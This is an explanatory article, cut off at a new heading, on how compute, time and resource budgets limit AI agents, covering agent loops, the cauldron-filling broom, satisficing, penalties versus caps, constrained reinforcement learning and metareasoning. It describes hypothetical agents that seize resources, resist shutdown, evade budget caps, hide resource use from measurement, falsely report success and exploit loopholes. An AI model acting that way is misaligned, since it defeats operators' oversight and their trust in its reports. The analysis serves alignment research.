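# Compute, time and resource budgets as limits on general task-solving systems

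## Why a general system needs a limit, and the kinds of limit

A compute, time or resource budget is a stated limit on what an artificial intelligence (AI) system may use on one task. It can apply to computation, running time, the number of actions the system takes, or the money and other resources it acquires. Budgets matter most for general systems, which accept many kinds of task and work out for themselves how to carry them out. The maker of a general system, unlike the maker of a dishwasher, does not know how much a task will use, because the system chooses the method and may choose a different one next time.

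Software developers set such limits because runs cost money and some go on far longer than anyone wants. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their operators intend, became interested in them for a more theoretical reason. They worried that a very capable system might use everything within its reach to pursue even a modest goal.

### How an agent works

Many of the general systems now in use are agents that run on a language model. The model takes in text and generates text to follow it. It reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word, and the companies that run such models usually bill by the token. Because the model produces only text, an agent adds a program that calls the model repeatedly and carries out the actions specified in its output.

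Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding program puts the user's request and standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model generates a response, a step called inference. The response is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call.

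One pass through the cycle is a step. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives an example in its documentation for developers who build on its coding agent, Claude Code. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file. In step one the model calls for the tests to run, and three fail. In step two it reads the source file and the test file. In step three it edits the source and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In step four it reports the fix and requests no tool, so the loop ends. (Anthropic's word for each of these passes is "turn". Bolin uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the agent's closing reply, which may take in hundreds of tool calls, so a limit of ten turns would mean very different things in the two vocabularies.)

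Some steps use more compute than others. The prompt grows with every tool result, so it is far longer at a late step than at an early one, although the provider can reuse much of the earlier computation. An agent can also start subagents, which are other model instances or programs that each do part of the task. In Anthropic's system, the main agent sees only a subagent's final response.

According to Anthropic, without limits the loop runs until the model finishes on its own, which is fine for a well-defined job but can take a long time with a request such as "improve this codebase". No state of the code counts as fully improved. Even a goal with a clear finishing point can need a budget, as the best-known example in the alignment literature suggests.

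### The cauldron that is never certainly full

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines a task in *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment. A task is a goal, or part of one, that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task in this sense, because it covers every paperclip anywhere, now and in the future, and more effort always yields a better result.

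The cauldron is a less obvious case. In Disney's film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse, as the sorcerer's apprentice, enchants a broomstick to fill a cauldron with water. The broom goes on pouring until the workshop floods. Mickey tries to destroy it, whereupon the broom repairs itself and makes further brooms that also pour. Yudkowsky supposes that Mickey had been careful enough to set a deadline of 1 pm. He then models the broom as an expected-utility maximizer, i.e., an agent that gives every possible outcome a number (its utility), averages those numbers according to how probable each outcome is under a given policy, or plan of action, and follows the policy with the highest average. The broom's utility function is as simple as it could be:

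U(o) = 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full in outcome o by the deadline, and U(o) = 0 otherwise.

This looks like a task. The goal concerns one cauldron, it expires at 1 pm, and a few buckets of water should earn the maximum score of 1.

The difficulty lies in the averaging. Since the only scores are 0 and 1, the expected utility of a policy π is simply the probability that the cauldron will be full if the broom follows π. That probability never reaches 1. The cauldron looks full, but the broom's cameras may be faulty, or an error in its memory may have given it a false record of the buckets so far. Cromwell's rule, a maxim of probability theory, advises against assigning a probability of exactly 1 to anything short of a logical truth, and a broom that reasons in this way will always leave some room for doubt. Another bucket reduces the doubt, by however little, and so has higher expected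 utility than stopping. After that bucket the comparison comes out the same way again. There can then be an endless series of policies, each more laborious than the one before, with

E[U | π₁] < E[U | π₂] < E[U | π₃] < … < 1,

and the broom does best by exerting as much effort as it can.

In a talk at Google, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained that a broom programmed to fill a cauldron will always look for ways to use spare resources to make success slightly more likely, even when it is already 99.9% sure of success (Soares 2017, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*). The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. The broom is executing the program Mickey wrote, not rebelling against it, and that program has no term for the state of the workshop floor.

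The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the same point about paperclips in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, summarises it, an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips will always gain more by becoming surer that there are ten than by stopping. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the argument to an AI that only wants one particular car to be red. Such an AI could still spend energy on making extra sure of the colour and on defences against anyone who might repaint the car. Unlike the cauldron task, this goal has no deadline, so the AI must also guard its success indefinitely. With a deadline, the AI would have no reason to keep guarding, but it would still be unsure whether the cauldron was full.

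The argument is sound for the agent it describes, but it assumes two things about that agent. First, it assumes that the broom's utility function ignores effort. If the function subtracted a penalty for each bucket, the broom would stop once the penalty exceeded the expected gain from another bucket, so the size of the penalty would determine when it stopped. Second, it assumes that the broom maximizes expected utility. The loop of a language-model agent contains no such calculation. It ends when the model writes a message without a tool call, and models routinely do this without checking their work many times. Eric Drexler, a researcher who has long argued against picturing AI as a single goal-driven actor, made a similar observation in EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), that the AI systems we can observe perform services with bounded time and resources.

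How reassuring this is depends on why present systems stop. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) used the term "mild optimization" for pursuing a goal well without trying harder than necessary, and noted that many systems of the time were mild only because they lacked resources and capabilities. Those constraints become harder to rely on as systems improve. The paper predates language-model agents, which might learn a sense of when a job is done from the human writing they train on. But a developer who counts on this is trusting a disposition that nobody specified, and the case for a deliberate limit does not depend on any current system behaving like the broom.

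### Settling for good enough

One remedy is to change the decision rule and leave the goal alone. Yudkowsky suggests making the broom a satisficer, an agent that looks for an acceptable policy rather than the best one. The broom counts a policy as acceptable if

E[U | π] ≥ 0.95,

i.e., if it gives at least a 95% chance of a cauldron that is at least 90% full. The broom finds such a policy, carries it out and does no more. The escalation stops because a policy with a 99.9% chance is no more acceptable than one with 95%. No series of ever more laborious plans exists in which each satisfies the rule better than the last. Yudkowsky concludes, with a "so far as we know", that this goal is a task.

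*A Little Puzzle about Termination*, an online post on the same problem, raises the objection that a threshold may not be enough. If the machine can never be certain that the cauldron is full, it can never be certain that it is 95% certain either, so it would start checking its own estimate. This seems to misread the rule. The agent only has to compare a number it has already computed with 0.95, which requires no further assurance about the number. The regress would be a problem only for an agent whose goal was to establish that its estimate was correct.

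A more serious weakness is that the rule sets a minimum but no maximum. Flooding the whole workshop also gives at least a 95% chance of a full cauldron, so the rule allows it. As Yudkowsky points out on Arbital, the rule also allows a policy that fills the cauldron and destroys the world after 1 pm. The broom adopts whichever acceptable policy its search finds first. Taylor and colleagues describe a clever system that must make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with a 99.9% probability of success. The first strategy it considers might be to make as many as is physically possible, which may well meet the requirement. Satisficing would work if the search always found easy strategies before extreme ones, but nothing guarantees that it will.

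A limited top-level goal doesn't ensure that a system's subprocesses are limited too. A subprocess that tries to improve memory efficiency "as far as possible" is open-ended even if it serves a broom with a 95% threshold. A satisficer's easiest acceptable plan might also be to build a machine that works harder than it does, as Yudkowsky and Soares observe in *Can we just make it lazy?*.

### What a budget limits, and where it sits

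A budget supplies the missing limit, but it restricts the resources the agent uses rather than the effects it has. There are four things to limit.

Computation is the processing that the model does while it works, usually measured in tokens. For the broom, it would be the amount of thinking it does about leaks and faulty cameras. Strands Agents, a software framework for building agents, can end a run after it has used a set number of tokens.

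Wall-clock time is the real time that passes, whether or not the agent is busy. Codex can attach a timeout to each command it runs. A time budget differs from the 1 pm deadline in Mickey's order, which was part of the goal. The deadline set when the cauldron had to be full but did nothing to restrain the broom before then.

Actions are what the agent does outside the model, such as a broom carrying buckets or a coding agent running commands. Developers usually count steps as a rough substitute. Anthropic notes that a cap of two would have stopped its test-fixing agent after it had diagnosed the problem but before it made the edit to fix it.

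Acquired resources include money, rented machines, access to accounts and, in the broom's case, more brooms. They are separate from the cost of running the agent, though the two are easy to confuse. The spending cap in Anthropic's software limits the total price of the tokens the model uses, so it is a computation budget expressed in dollars. If the agent ordered goods with a customer's credit card, the cap would not count that purchase.

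None of the four kinds of limit can replace the others. Ten subagents working in parallel can do ten hours of work in one hour of clock time. A single command that uses one action and a few tokens can start a job that occupies a rented server for a week.

Limits also differ in where they sit. A resource penalty is part of the agent's objective, which subtracts an amount from the score for each unit of resource used. A hard cap sits outside the objective, and another program enforces it by stopping the work or refusing further requests once the agent has used its allowance. A soft limit falls between the two. It is a threshold that triggers a warning or that the agent is asked to respect, but it doesn't stop the work.

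The division between inside and outside follows one that Bostrom drew in 2014 between motivation selection, which shapes what an AI wants, and capability control, which restricts what it can do. The closest precedent for the compute budget is a method of capability control he called stunting. John Danaher's summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies lists its forms as slow hardware, reduced memory, or a restricted supply of data. Bostrom saw a dilemma in stunting, because too much leaves just another piece of dumb software and too little leaves a system able to overcome its handicaps. A budget for one task is less drastic, since the operator can set it afresh for each job and raise it when the work proves harder than expected. The operator still faces the dilemma, but one task at a time and with some experience of similar tasks.

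Yudkowsky's Arbital entry *Limited AGI* gives a reason to think that the middle ground exists. A system that only performs tasks of limited scope may need only limited material and cognitive powers, so its makers can decline to run a dangerous search instead of trying to ensure that the search returns a safe answer. According to the entry, limiting particular skills is harder than it looks, because a general system has no separate modules for cars and planes that a designer could set at different strengths. Budgets avoid this obstacle because they restrict how much the system does, whatever the subject. They still face the entry's other obstacle, which is that greater powers are useful for almost any goal.

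It therefore matters where the limit is placed. An outside cap works whatever the agent's objective is, but a maximizer that falls short because of the cap has a reason to get around it, just as the broom in Soares's talk has a reason to resist being switched off. A penalty inside the objective gives the agent its own reason to use fewer resources, but somebody must choose the right size for the penalty and get the agent to care about it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the second step to fail. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they predict that training a system to avoid excess effort would produce "something like a surface patch", which would not survive in a system capable enough to, say, cure cancer. This is a judgement based on alignment research in general, and they offer no experiment on effort itself.

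Taylor and colleagues note that makers of computer games already limit computation successfully. They often restrict how far ahead a computer opponent can search, since in chess and similar games an unrestricted one would easily beat any human player. This works because the designers want weaker play. An operator who wants a cauldron filled or a disease cured wants the work done well and without drastic side effects, so Taylor and colleagues hope for a system that reaches its goal quickly and with little waste, rather than one that is merely less intelligent. A cap of twenty buckets would have kept the workshop from flooding, but a cap of twenty actions might not have, if one of them was to burst a water main. The main question about every kind of budget is whether a limit on the process also limits the result.

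## Putting a price on resources in the agent's objective

A penalty on each unit of a resource used would have given the broom in the cauldron example a point at which to stop. That point depends on the size of the penalty, the value of the task and how quickly the benefit of extra effort shrinks.

### A small model of effort

Suppose a task is worth V if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the agent chooses how many units of effort, e, to put in. A unit might be a bucket of water or ten thousand tokens. Let the probability of success be

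p(e) = 1 − exp(−ke),

where k sets how fast effort pays off. With k = 0.5, the first unit gives a 39% chance of success, and every further unit removes 39% of whatever chance of failure remains. If each unit costs λ, the agent's expected score is

V × (1 − exp(−ke)) − λe.

A little more effort raises the first term at the rate kV exp(−ke), which shrinks as e grows, while the cost rises at the constant rate λ. The agent stops where the two rates are equal:

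e* = (1/k) ln(kV/λ).

With λ = 1 and a task worth 100, the agent stops at about 8 units, with a 98% chance of success. If the task is worth 1,000,000, it stops at about 26, so a ten-thousandfold increase in value only slightly more than triples the effort. Misjudging the task's value, V, by a factor of ten changes the effort by fewer than five units, so pricing resources appears to tolerate large errors in V.

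That forgiveness comes from the assumption that every unit removes the same share of the remaining doubt. Suppose instead that

p(e) = 1 − 1/(1 + ke).

The first bit of effort reduces doubt as quickly as before, but further effort reduces it much more slowly, as it might in a search for an obscure bug. The stopping point becomes e* = (1/k)(√(kV/λ) − 1). A task worth 100 now gets about 12 units of effort, and a task worth 1,000,000 gets about 1,400.

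A hard cap of 20 units holds in every one of these cases, whatever the task is worth and however slowly effort pays off.

| Returns to effort | Value of task | Price of 1, no cap | Price of 1 and cap of 20 | Cap of 20, no price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 7.8 units (98% success) | 7.8 units (98%) | 20 units (99.995%) |
| Fast | 1,000,000 | 26.2 units (99.9998%) | 20 units (99.995%) | 20 units (99.995%) |
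| Slow | 100 | 12.1 units (86%) | 12.1 units (86%) | 20 units (91%) |
| Slow | 1,000,000 | 1,412 units (99.9%) | 20 units (91%) | 20 units (91%) |

On the million-point task, the cap lowers the agent's expected score by about 37 points with fast returns and about 88,000 with slow returns. The second loss is large if the task really is worth a million, but if the million came from a badly specified objective, the cap has kept the agent from using 1,400 units on something nobody valued.

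The last column of the table shows that an agent with a cap but no price uses all 20 units on every task, even when the last units add little. On the easy task worth 100, the last 12 units raise the chance of success by two percentage points, a gain of 2 points. An agent with a price in its objective does not use those units. A capped agent also has an incentive to get around its cap. In the model, a 21st unit would add about 4,000 points on the million-point task with slow returns. An agent with a price instead has an incentive to keep some of its use from being measured.

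An agent penalized for using resources may also skimp on the work. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) models a personal assistant that chooses a hidden level of effort between 0 and 1, which lowers its payoff by an amount that grows with the square of the effort. The assistant also has an allowance for computation and receives a bonus when it reports success. If nobody verifies the outcome, it does best by always reporting success, so the bonus gives it no reason to make an effort that would lower its payoff. A resource penalty therefore needs to be paired with a reliable check on results.

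### From a limit to a price

Designers can also state the limit and let an algorithm find the price. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent moves through a series of states. In each state it chooses an action and receives a reward, and the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and the action. The constrained version adds a cost to each step and a limit on the total. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), the cost usually represents either unsafe behaviour or the use of a resource. The problem is to

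maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J(π) is the expected total reward under policy π, J_C(π) is the expected total cost and d is the limit. The Lagrangian form, which *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives in current notation, moves the limit into the objective:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

For any fixed value of the Lagrange multiplier λ, the term λd is constant and does not affect the choice of policy, so the agent maximizes J(π) − λJ_C(π). This objective penalizes resource use at a rate of λ per unit.

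Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the price, called the multiplier, rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when it stays within it. A designer can therefore set a limit of 20 units without guessing what price would produce it.

The right price would be hard to guess. In the effort model, the price that makes the agent stop at exactly 20 is 0.0023 for the task worth 100 with fast returns and about 4,100 for the task worth 1,000,000 with slow returns, nearly two million times as high. The algorithm can find the right price only from many attempts at similar tasks, so an agent that takes on an unfamiliar task uses a price tuned to other tasks during training.

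### Limits on the average and limits on every run

J_C(π) is an expected cost, an average over all the ways a run could go. An agent that uses 1,000 units in 1% of its runs and none in the rest uses 10 units on average, so it satisfies a limit of 10.

Such a policy can even be the best one available. If a job succeeds only when the agent uses at least 1,000 units, an agent with an average limit of 10 does best to attempt the job once in every hundred runs, while an agent limited to 10 on every run can never succeed. Solutions that involve chance are normal in constrained problems. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M limits there is an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a policy with no randomness. With a single budget, the agent therefore needs to choose at random in at most one state.

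No fixed price makes the agent prefer that coin toss. If the price per unit is below V/1,000, the agent attempts the job every time and uses 1,000 units on average. If it is above V/1,000, the agent never tries. At exactly V/1,000 all mixtures score the same, so the objective doesn't favour one attempt in a hundred. *ReLOAD* (2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that one can solve a constrained problem by finding the best multiplier and folding it into a single reward. This works roughly when the limit is extreme, but not in general.

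*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) also constructs a simple problem whose best policy no weighted sum of the rewards can induce. The paper's solution is to keep changing the multiplier while the agent acts and to show the agent its current value. In the 1,000-unit job, a price that rose sharply after each attempt and fell gradually while the agent was idle would produce occasional attempts.

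An operator with a fixed amount of money usually needs a stronger guarantee than an average. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety limit. Two of them express the difference directly:

E[total cost] ≤ d, and P(total cost ≤ d) = 1.

The formula on the left limits the mean, while the one on the right limits every run, except for events of probability zero. Much of the best-known work on safe reinforcement learning uses the mean, partly because it fits easily into the Lagrangian. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the mean constraint and states that it does not guarantee that each realized trajectory stays within the limit.

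*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows how much a limit on damage in every episode can differ from a limit on average damage. The agent in its example has two actions. Going left earns one unit of reward, does one unit of damage and leaves the agent where it is. Going right ends the episode. If damage may not exceed 5 in any episode, the best policy is to go left five times and then right. If damage may not exceed 5 on average, the best policy that looks only at the current state goes left with probability 5/6 each time. That policy averages 5 units of damage per episode, but about a third of its episodes exceed 5 and roughly one in forty reaches 20 or more.

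To respect a limit on every run, the agent must know how much of its budget is left, because the right action depends on it. Castellano and colleagues therefore add the remaining budget to the description of the state, and prove that the agent needs no other memory. For each action in each state, they then calculate the smallest remaining budget that guarantees the agent can stay within the limit. The calculation uses the worst possible outcome, however unlikely, instead of the average. The agent may take an action only if it has at least that much left.

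A hard cap enforced from outside can stop a job halfway through, after the agent has used resources but before it has produced anything. An agent that tracks its remaining budget can avoid this by declining a job that might need six units when it has only five.

Knowing that the run will end can also change how much risk the agent takes. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) models an agent that collects gains and losses and must stop for good when its budget reaches zero. The agent has to weigh its chance of surviving to the end as well as its immediate reward. It may refuse a gamble with a better average result because a loss that emptied its budget would rule out all later rewards. The budget cap causes this attitude to risk, which the designer may not have intended.

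### Where prices go wrong

The effect of a price depends on the value of the task. In the effort model, an agent does nothing once λ reaches kV, which is 50 for the task worth 100. Designers of impact penalties, which lower an agent's score for its side effects on the world, also have to choose a scale. *Low impact agency* (2023) suggests starting with a penalty so heavy that the agent does nothing and lowering it until the agent completes the task. The paper warns that a setting that looks safe may not be, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that the designer doesn't. This is less of a concern for tokens or dollars, which the operator can see on a bill after each trial.

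Sometimes no penalty size works well. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe environments so sensitive that almost any action counts as a large impact. In these environments, the agent does nothing unless the penalty is small, and a small penalty may not prevent the harm. The 1,000-unit job is the equivalent for resources, because a slight change in price switches the agent from no effort to full effort.

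Agents also have a reason to replace priced resources with unpriced ones. Suppose an agent can solve a problem either by reasoning, at a price per token, or by running a brute-force search on a rented server that its objective doesn't price. It will reason as little as it can and run the server for as long as that helps at all. Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's more general point that an optimizer whose objective covers only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

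*Consequences of Misaligned AI* proves this in a model where a robot that optimizes one fixed, incomplete objective forever reliably leaves the human worse off than at the start. Its supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), explains that the human cannot avoid the problem by listing everything that matters, because the list is too long to write. In theory, the human does gain by revising the objective at regular intervals as resources shift. For an operator, this would mean tracking which resources the agent uses and adjusting their prices as it finds substitutes. Caps have the same weakness, since a cap on tokens does not limit the agent's use of the server either.

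The agent also optimizes the penalty as hard as the rest of its objective. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes an AI that must paint one car pink with as little side impact as possible. It would keep trying to push its measured impact closer to zero, so any small flaw in the measure would matter a great deal. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that is rewarded for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks, and penalized for making the world differ from how it would have been without the agent. Its best plan is to lift the vase, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt. Similarly, an agent penalized only for the machines it held at the end of a task could rent a thousand and release them just before the end.

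Raising a penalty on resource use doesn't necessarily make it work. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a language model in simulations of real regulations with later amendments removed. They multiplied the points the model could lose by factors from 0 to 20. Heavier penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but even at a factor of 20 the model rediscovered most of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed. The penalties were for bad outcomes, not for using tokens or time, so this is only indirect evidence about resource penalties. It suggests that increasing a penalty won't fix it if the agent has learned to avoid it.

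### Penalizing excess optimization

A price per token penalizes long searches, but it doesn't measure how extreme the resulting plan is. An agent that notices a glitch in ten tokens is penalized for only ten tokens, even if it uses the glitch in an extreme way. Taylor and colleagues proposed looking for a regularizer, an extra term in the system's objective, that would directly discourage "optimizing too hard".

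"Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (2016) offers no formula for penalizing too much optimization. It was not clear how to measure optimization, although some existing metrics came close to measuring the capability for it, and the paper reports no known attempts to regularize against too much of it. It suggests building test environments like classic Atari games, with glitches that a clever sequence of moves could exploit, and looking for designs that score well without using them. The problem would be much simpler if systems did not outsource computation, because designers could then tune a system's abilities until its results were just good enough, without worrying that it would obtain more computing power elsewhere.

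Outsourcing undermines a penalty on effort, because starting a second, harder-working optimizer may take the first agent very little effort. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* argues that subagents can defeat impact penalties too.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) assumes that the task's unknown value lies within a known bound, B. The paper makes its impact penalty large enough to outweigh anything the task could contribute, so an optimal agent always chooses the option with the least impact.

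If that weighting applied from the first unit of effort, the agent would never start work. It becomes useful if the price begins only after an allowance. In the effort model, an extra unit never adds more than kV, whether returns are fast or slow. So if V can't exceed B, charging more than kB for every unit after the 20th makes the agent choose to stop at 20 or earlier. Putting this price in the objective then has the same effect as the cap, provided that the bound on V is correct and the agent really has that objective.

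*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes a method that uses targets instead of prices. The designer names several totals and a region in which their expected values should fall. The agent uses safety and performance criteria to choose among the plans that meet this target. If effort were one of the totals, the designer might ask for a 95% to 97% chance of success on the fast-returns task with an expected effort of 6 to 7 units, and the agent would gain nothing by exceeding those ranges. The method assumes a complete model of the environment, and its guarantee applies only to expected totals. It would therefore permit the policy of using 1,000 units once in a hundred runs if an average of 10 were acceptable.

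### When to use a price and when to use a cap

Economists have long compared taxes, which put a price on pollution, with quotas, which cap its quantity. *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (Pizer, 1997) explains that a price fixes the marginal cost of compliance but leaves the quantity uncertain, while a quota fixes the quantity but leaves the marginal cost uncertain. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) restates Weitzman's 1974 rule that a regulator should prefer a price when the marginal benefit of control changes less steeply than its marginal cost, and a quantity when the reverse is true.

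For an operator, the benefit of control is the harm avoided when the agent uses one unit fewer, and the drawback is the task value lost. If the only harm is the bill, every token costs the same, so the marginal benefit is flat and the rule favours a price. The rule favours a cap when harm rises sharply past some point, for instance when a job exhausts an account that other people depend on. It also favours a cap when the value of another unit hardly changes as effort grows, because a small mistake in the price then produces a large change in use. This is why the price of 1 in the effort model gave 12 units on one task and 1,412 on another.

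The economists' rule assumes that the polluter pays the tax. An operator can't inspect a trained model to confirm that a per-token penalty during training has become part of the model's objective, which is a reason to keep an outside cap as well. With a price of 1 and a cap of 20, the modeled agent uses 8 or 12 units on the ordinary tasks, and the cap takes effect only on the two tasks where the agent would otherwise use more than 20.

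## How an agent can decide how much to compute

In the effort model of the last section, a designer who knows how quickly effort improves results can calculate the stopping point in advance. An agent working on a task rarely knows this, so it has to judge partway through whether more thinking is likely to improve what it does next. Researchers call this metareasoning, which means reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop computing and act. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to 1968, when the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a chess program choose which lines to explore according to how much each was likely to improve its move.

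### The value of one more computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the idea its standard form in 1991. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write the value of a computation c, for an agent with beliefs b, as

VOC(c, b) = E[max over a′ of E(U(a′) | b′)] − max over a of E(U(a) | b) − cost(c).

The first term is the value of the best action after the agent sees the result and updates its beliefs to b′, averaged over the possible results. The second is the value of the best action now. A computation that cannot change the agent's choice therefore has no value, however much the agent would learn from it. If no computation has a positive value, the agent stops thinking and acts. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) defines a similar quantity, the expected value of computation, which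 depends on the agent's best default action and on the stakes.

A small example adapted from Hay and colleagues illustrates the rule. An agent must choose between two plans for a task worth 100 points. Plan A works half the time. Plan B works either one-third or two-thirds of the time, and the agent considers the two rates equally likely. The agent can simulate plan B any number of times, but it loses 1 point for each simulation.

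Before any simulation, each plan is worth 50 points. If a simulation of B succeeds, B's chance of working rises to 5/9 and B is worth 55.6 points. If the simulation fails, the agent chooses A and still expects 50. The two results are equally likely, so the agent expects 52.8 points after the simulation. The agent runs the simulation because the gain of 2.8 points is more than the 1 point deducted for running it.

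Suppose the first simulation succeeds. A second would either raise plan B's value to 60 or return it to 50, and the expected value is 55.6, the same as B's current value. The second simulation therefore has a value of −1, so the agent stops and chooses B.

On a more valuable task, this reasoning would stop the agent too soon. One failure can't make A the better plan, but two in a row can, and the probability of that is 2/9. The chance to switch is worth 1.2 points on the 100-point task, which is less than the simulations cost. On a 1,000-point task it is worth 12.3 points, and two more simulations cost only 2. Hay and colleagues note that the one-step rule, which Russell and Wefald used as an approximation, tends to stop early because changing the agent's choice often takes more than one computation. Russell and Wefald's full definition, as *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates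 it, counts the benefit of performing c and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of the whole sequence.

In this example, the best policy is to keep simulating until the numbers of successes and failures differ by a margin that depends on the stakes.

| Value of task | Margin at which the best policy stops | Average number of simulations | Upper bound on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
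| 100 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 14 | 83 |
| 1,000,000 | 15 | 45 | 83,333 |

The last column is an upper bound. Hay and colleagues prove that the expected number of computations under the best policy cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Here, knowing plan B's true success rate would be worth one-twelfth of the value of the task. The actual averages grow far more slowly than the bound because each extra point of margin roughly halves the chance of choosing the wrong plan. If evidence accumulated more slowly, the average could come closer to the bound.

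The bound also applies only to the average. On the 1,000-point task, about one run in 15 takes more than 30 simulations and about one in 135 takes more than 50, because the results can keep returning to a tie. Some problems have a fixed maximum. If the agent initially considered every success rate for plan B equally likely, it would run at most 22 simulations on the 100-point task and 247 on the 1,000-point task, by a theorem in the same paper. But in general, an agent that follows the stopping rule perfectly can continue for any length of time, and its own beliefs will justify continuing at every step.

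So far this section has treated the penalty for computing as fixed, but often the penalty comes from delay. Eric Horvitz's 1987 paper *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* gives an example from intensive care, in which a control system must decide whether to give a costly treatment to a patient whose breathing is changing quickly. More computation gives a more precise probability that the patient has the condition being treated, but any answer becomes less valuable as the patient waits. The product of precision and value rises, peaks and then falls, and the system should act at the peak even though further computation would still improve its estimate.

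If the patient suddenly gets worse, an answer loses value faster as time passes. The best time to stop computing comes earlier, and a different method can become the best one. In Horvitz's example, a cruder method that improves quickly at first becomes a better choice than a slower one that is eventually more precise. Under severe time pressure, a stored default rule may be better than any computed result.

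### Counting the cost of deciding

Working out the value of a computation also takes computation. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, point out that resources used for metareasoning are no longer available for solving the problem, so an agent has to divide its budget between the two. Choosing that division takes reasoning too, and an agent that always reasoned first about how much to reason would never start on the problem. Finding the best division can also be harder than the original problem. Even when each action is extremely simple to evaluate, allocating thinking time among several possible actions is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

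Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid this regress by changing what has to be optimal. They compare four standards of rationality, and a chess program illustrates the differences.

Under *perfect rationality*, a game-playing program always makes the move that maximizes its expected score. No real program can do this, because choosing a move takes time on the clock. Under *calculative rationality*, the program eventually returns the move that would have been right when it began, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time. Under *metalevel rationality*, the program chooses the best sequence of computations for each move, but the standard leaves out the time this choice takes.

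*Bounded optimality* applies to the whole program instead of to its moves or computations. For a machine M, let L be the set of all programs that M can run, and let V(l, M, E) be the value that program l achieves when it runs on M in the environment E. The bounded-optimal program is

l* = argmax over l in L of V(l, M, E).

A computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs. Most of them don't play chess at all, but at least one has the best expected results under tournament conditions, so a bounded-optimal program always exists. Any time a program takes to decide what to think about lowers its results, so the definition already accounts for the time used by metareasoning. The bounded-optimal program may do no explicit metareasoning, for example if always searching six moves ahead wins more games than carefully calculating when to stop.

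The difficulty moves to the designer, who has to find the program. Russell and Subramanian do this for a simple class of agents that run a series of decision procedures, each with a known running time and a known quality. The best program depends on how time matters:

- With a known deadline, the agent should run the single best procedure that finishes in time.
- With a fixed cost per second, it should run the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the cost.
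- With an uncertain deadline, it may do best to run several procedures in order of increasing quality, so that it has some answer whenever the deadline comes.

In one example of an uncertain deadline, an agent has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. If the agent runs all three in order, it has an answer of quality 0.2 from second 2 and one of quality 0.5 from second 7, but the third procedure would finish too late, at second 14. The deadline falls between seconds 2 and 7 with probability 0.5 and after second 7 with probability 0.3, so the expected quality is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

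In this case, running the 5-second procedure alone scores the same. In a simulated mail sorter, where each letter's address must be read before the next letter arrives, the best sequence of address-reading networks beat the best single network by about 7% when letters arrived every ten seconds on average. The gain required no extra hardware and grew as arrival times became less regular.

### Algorithms that always have an answer

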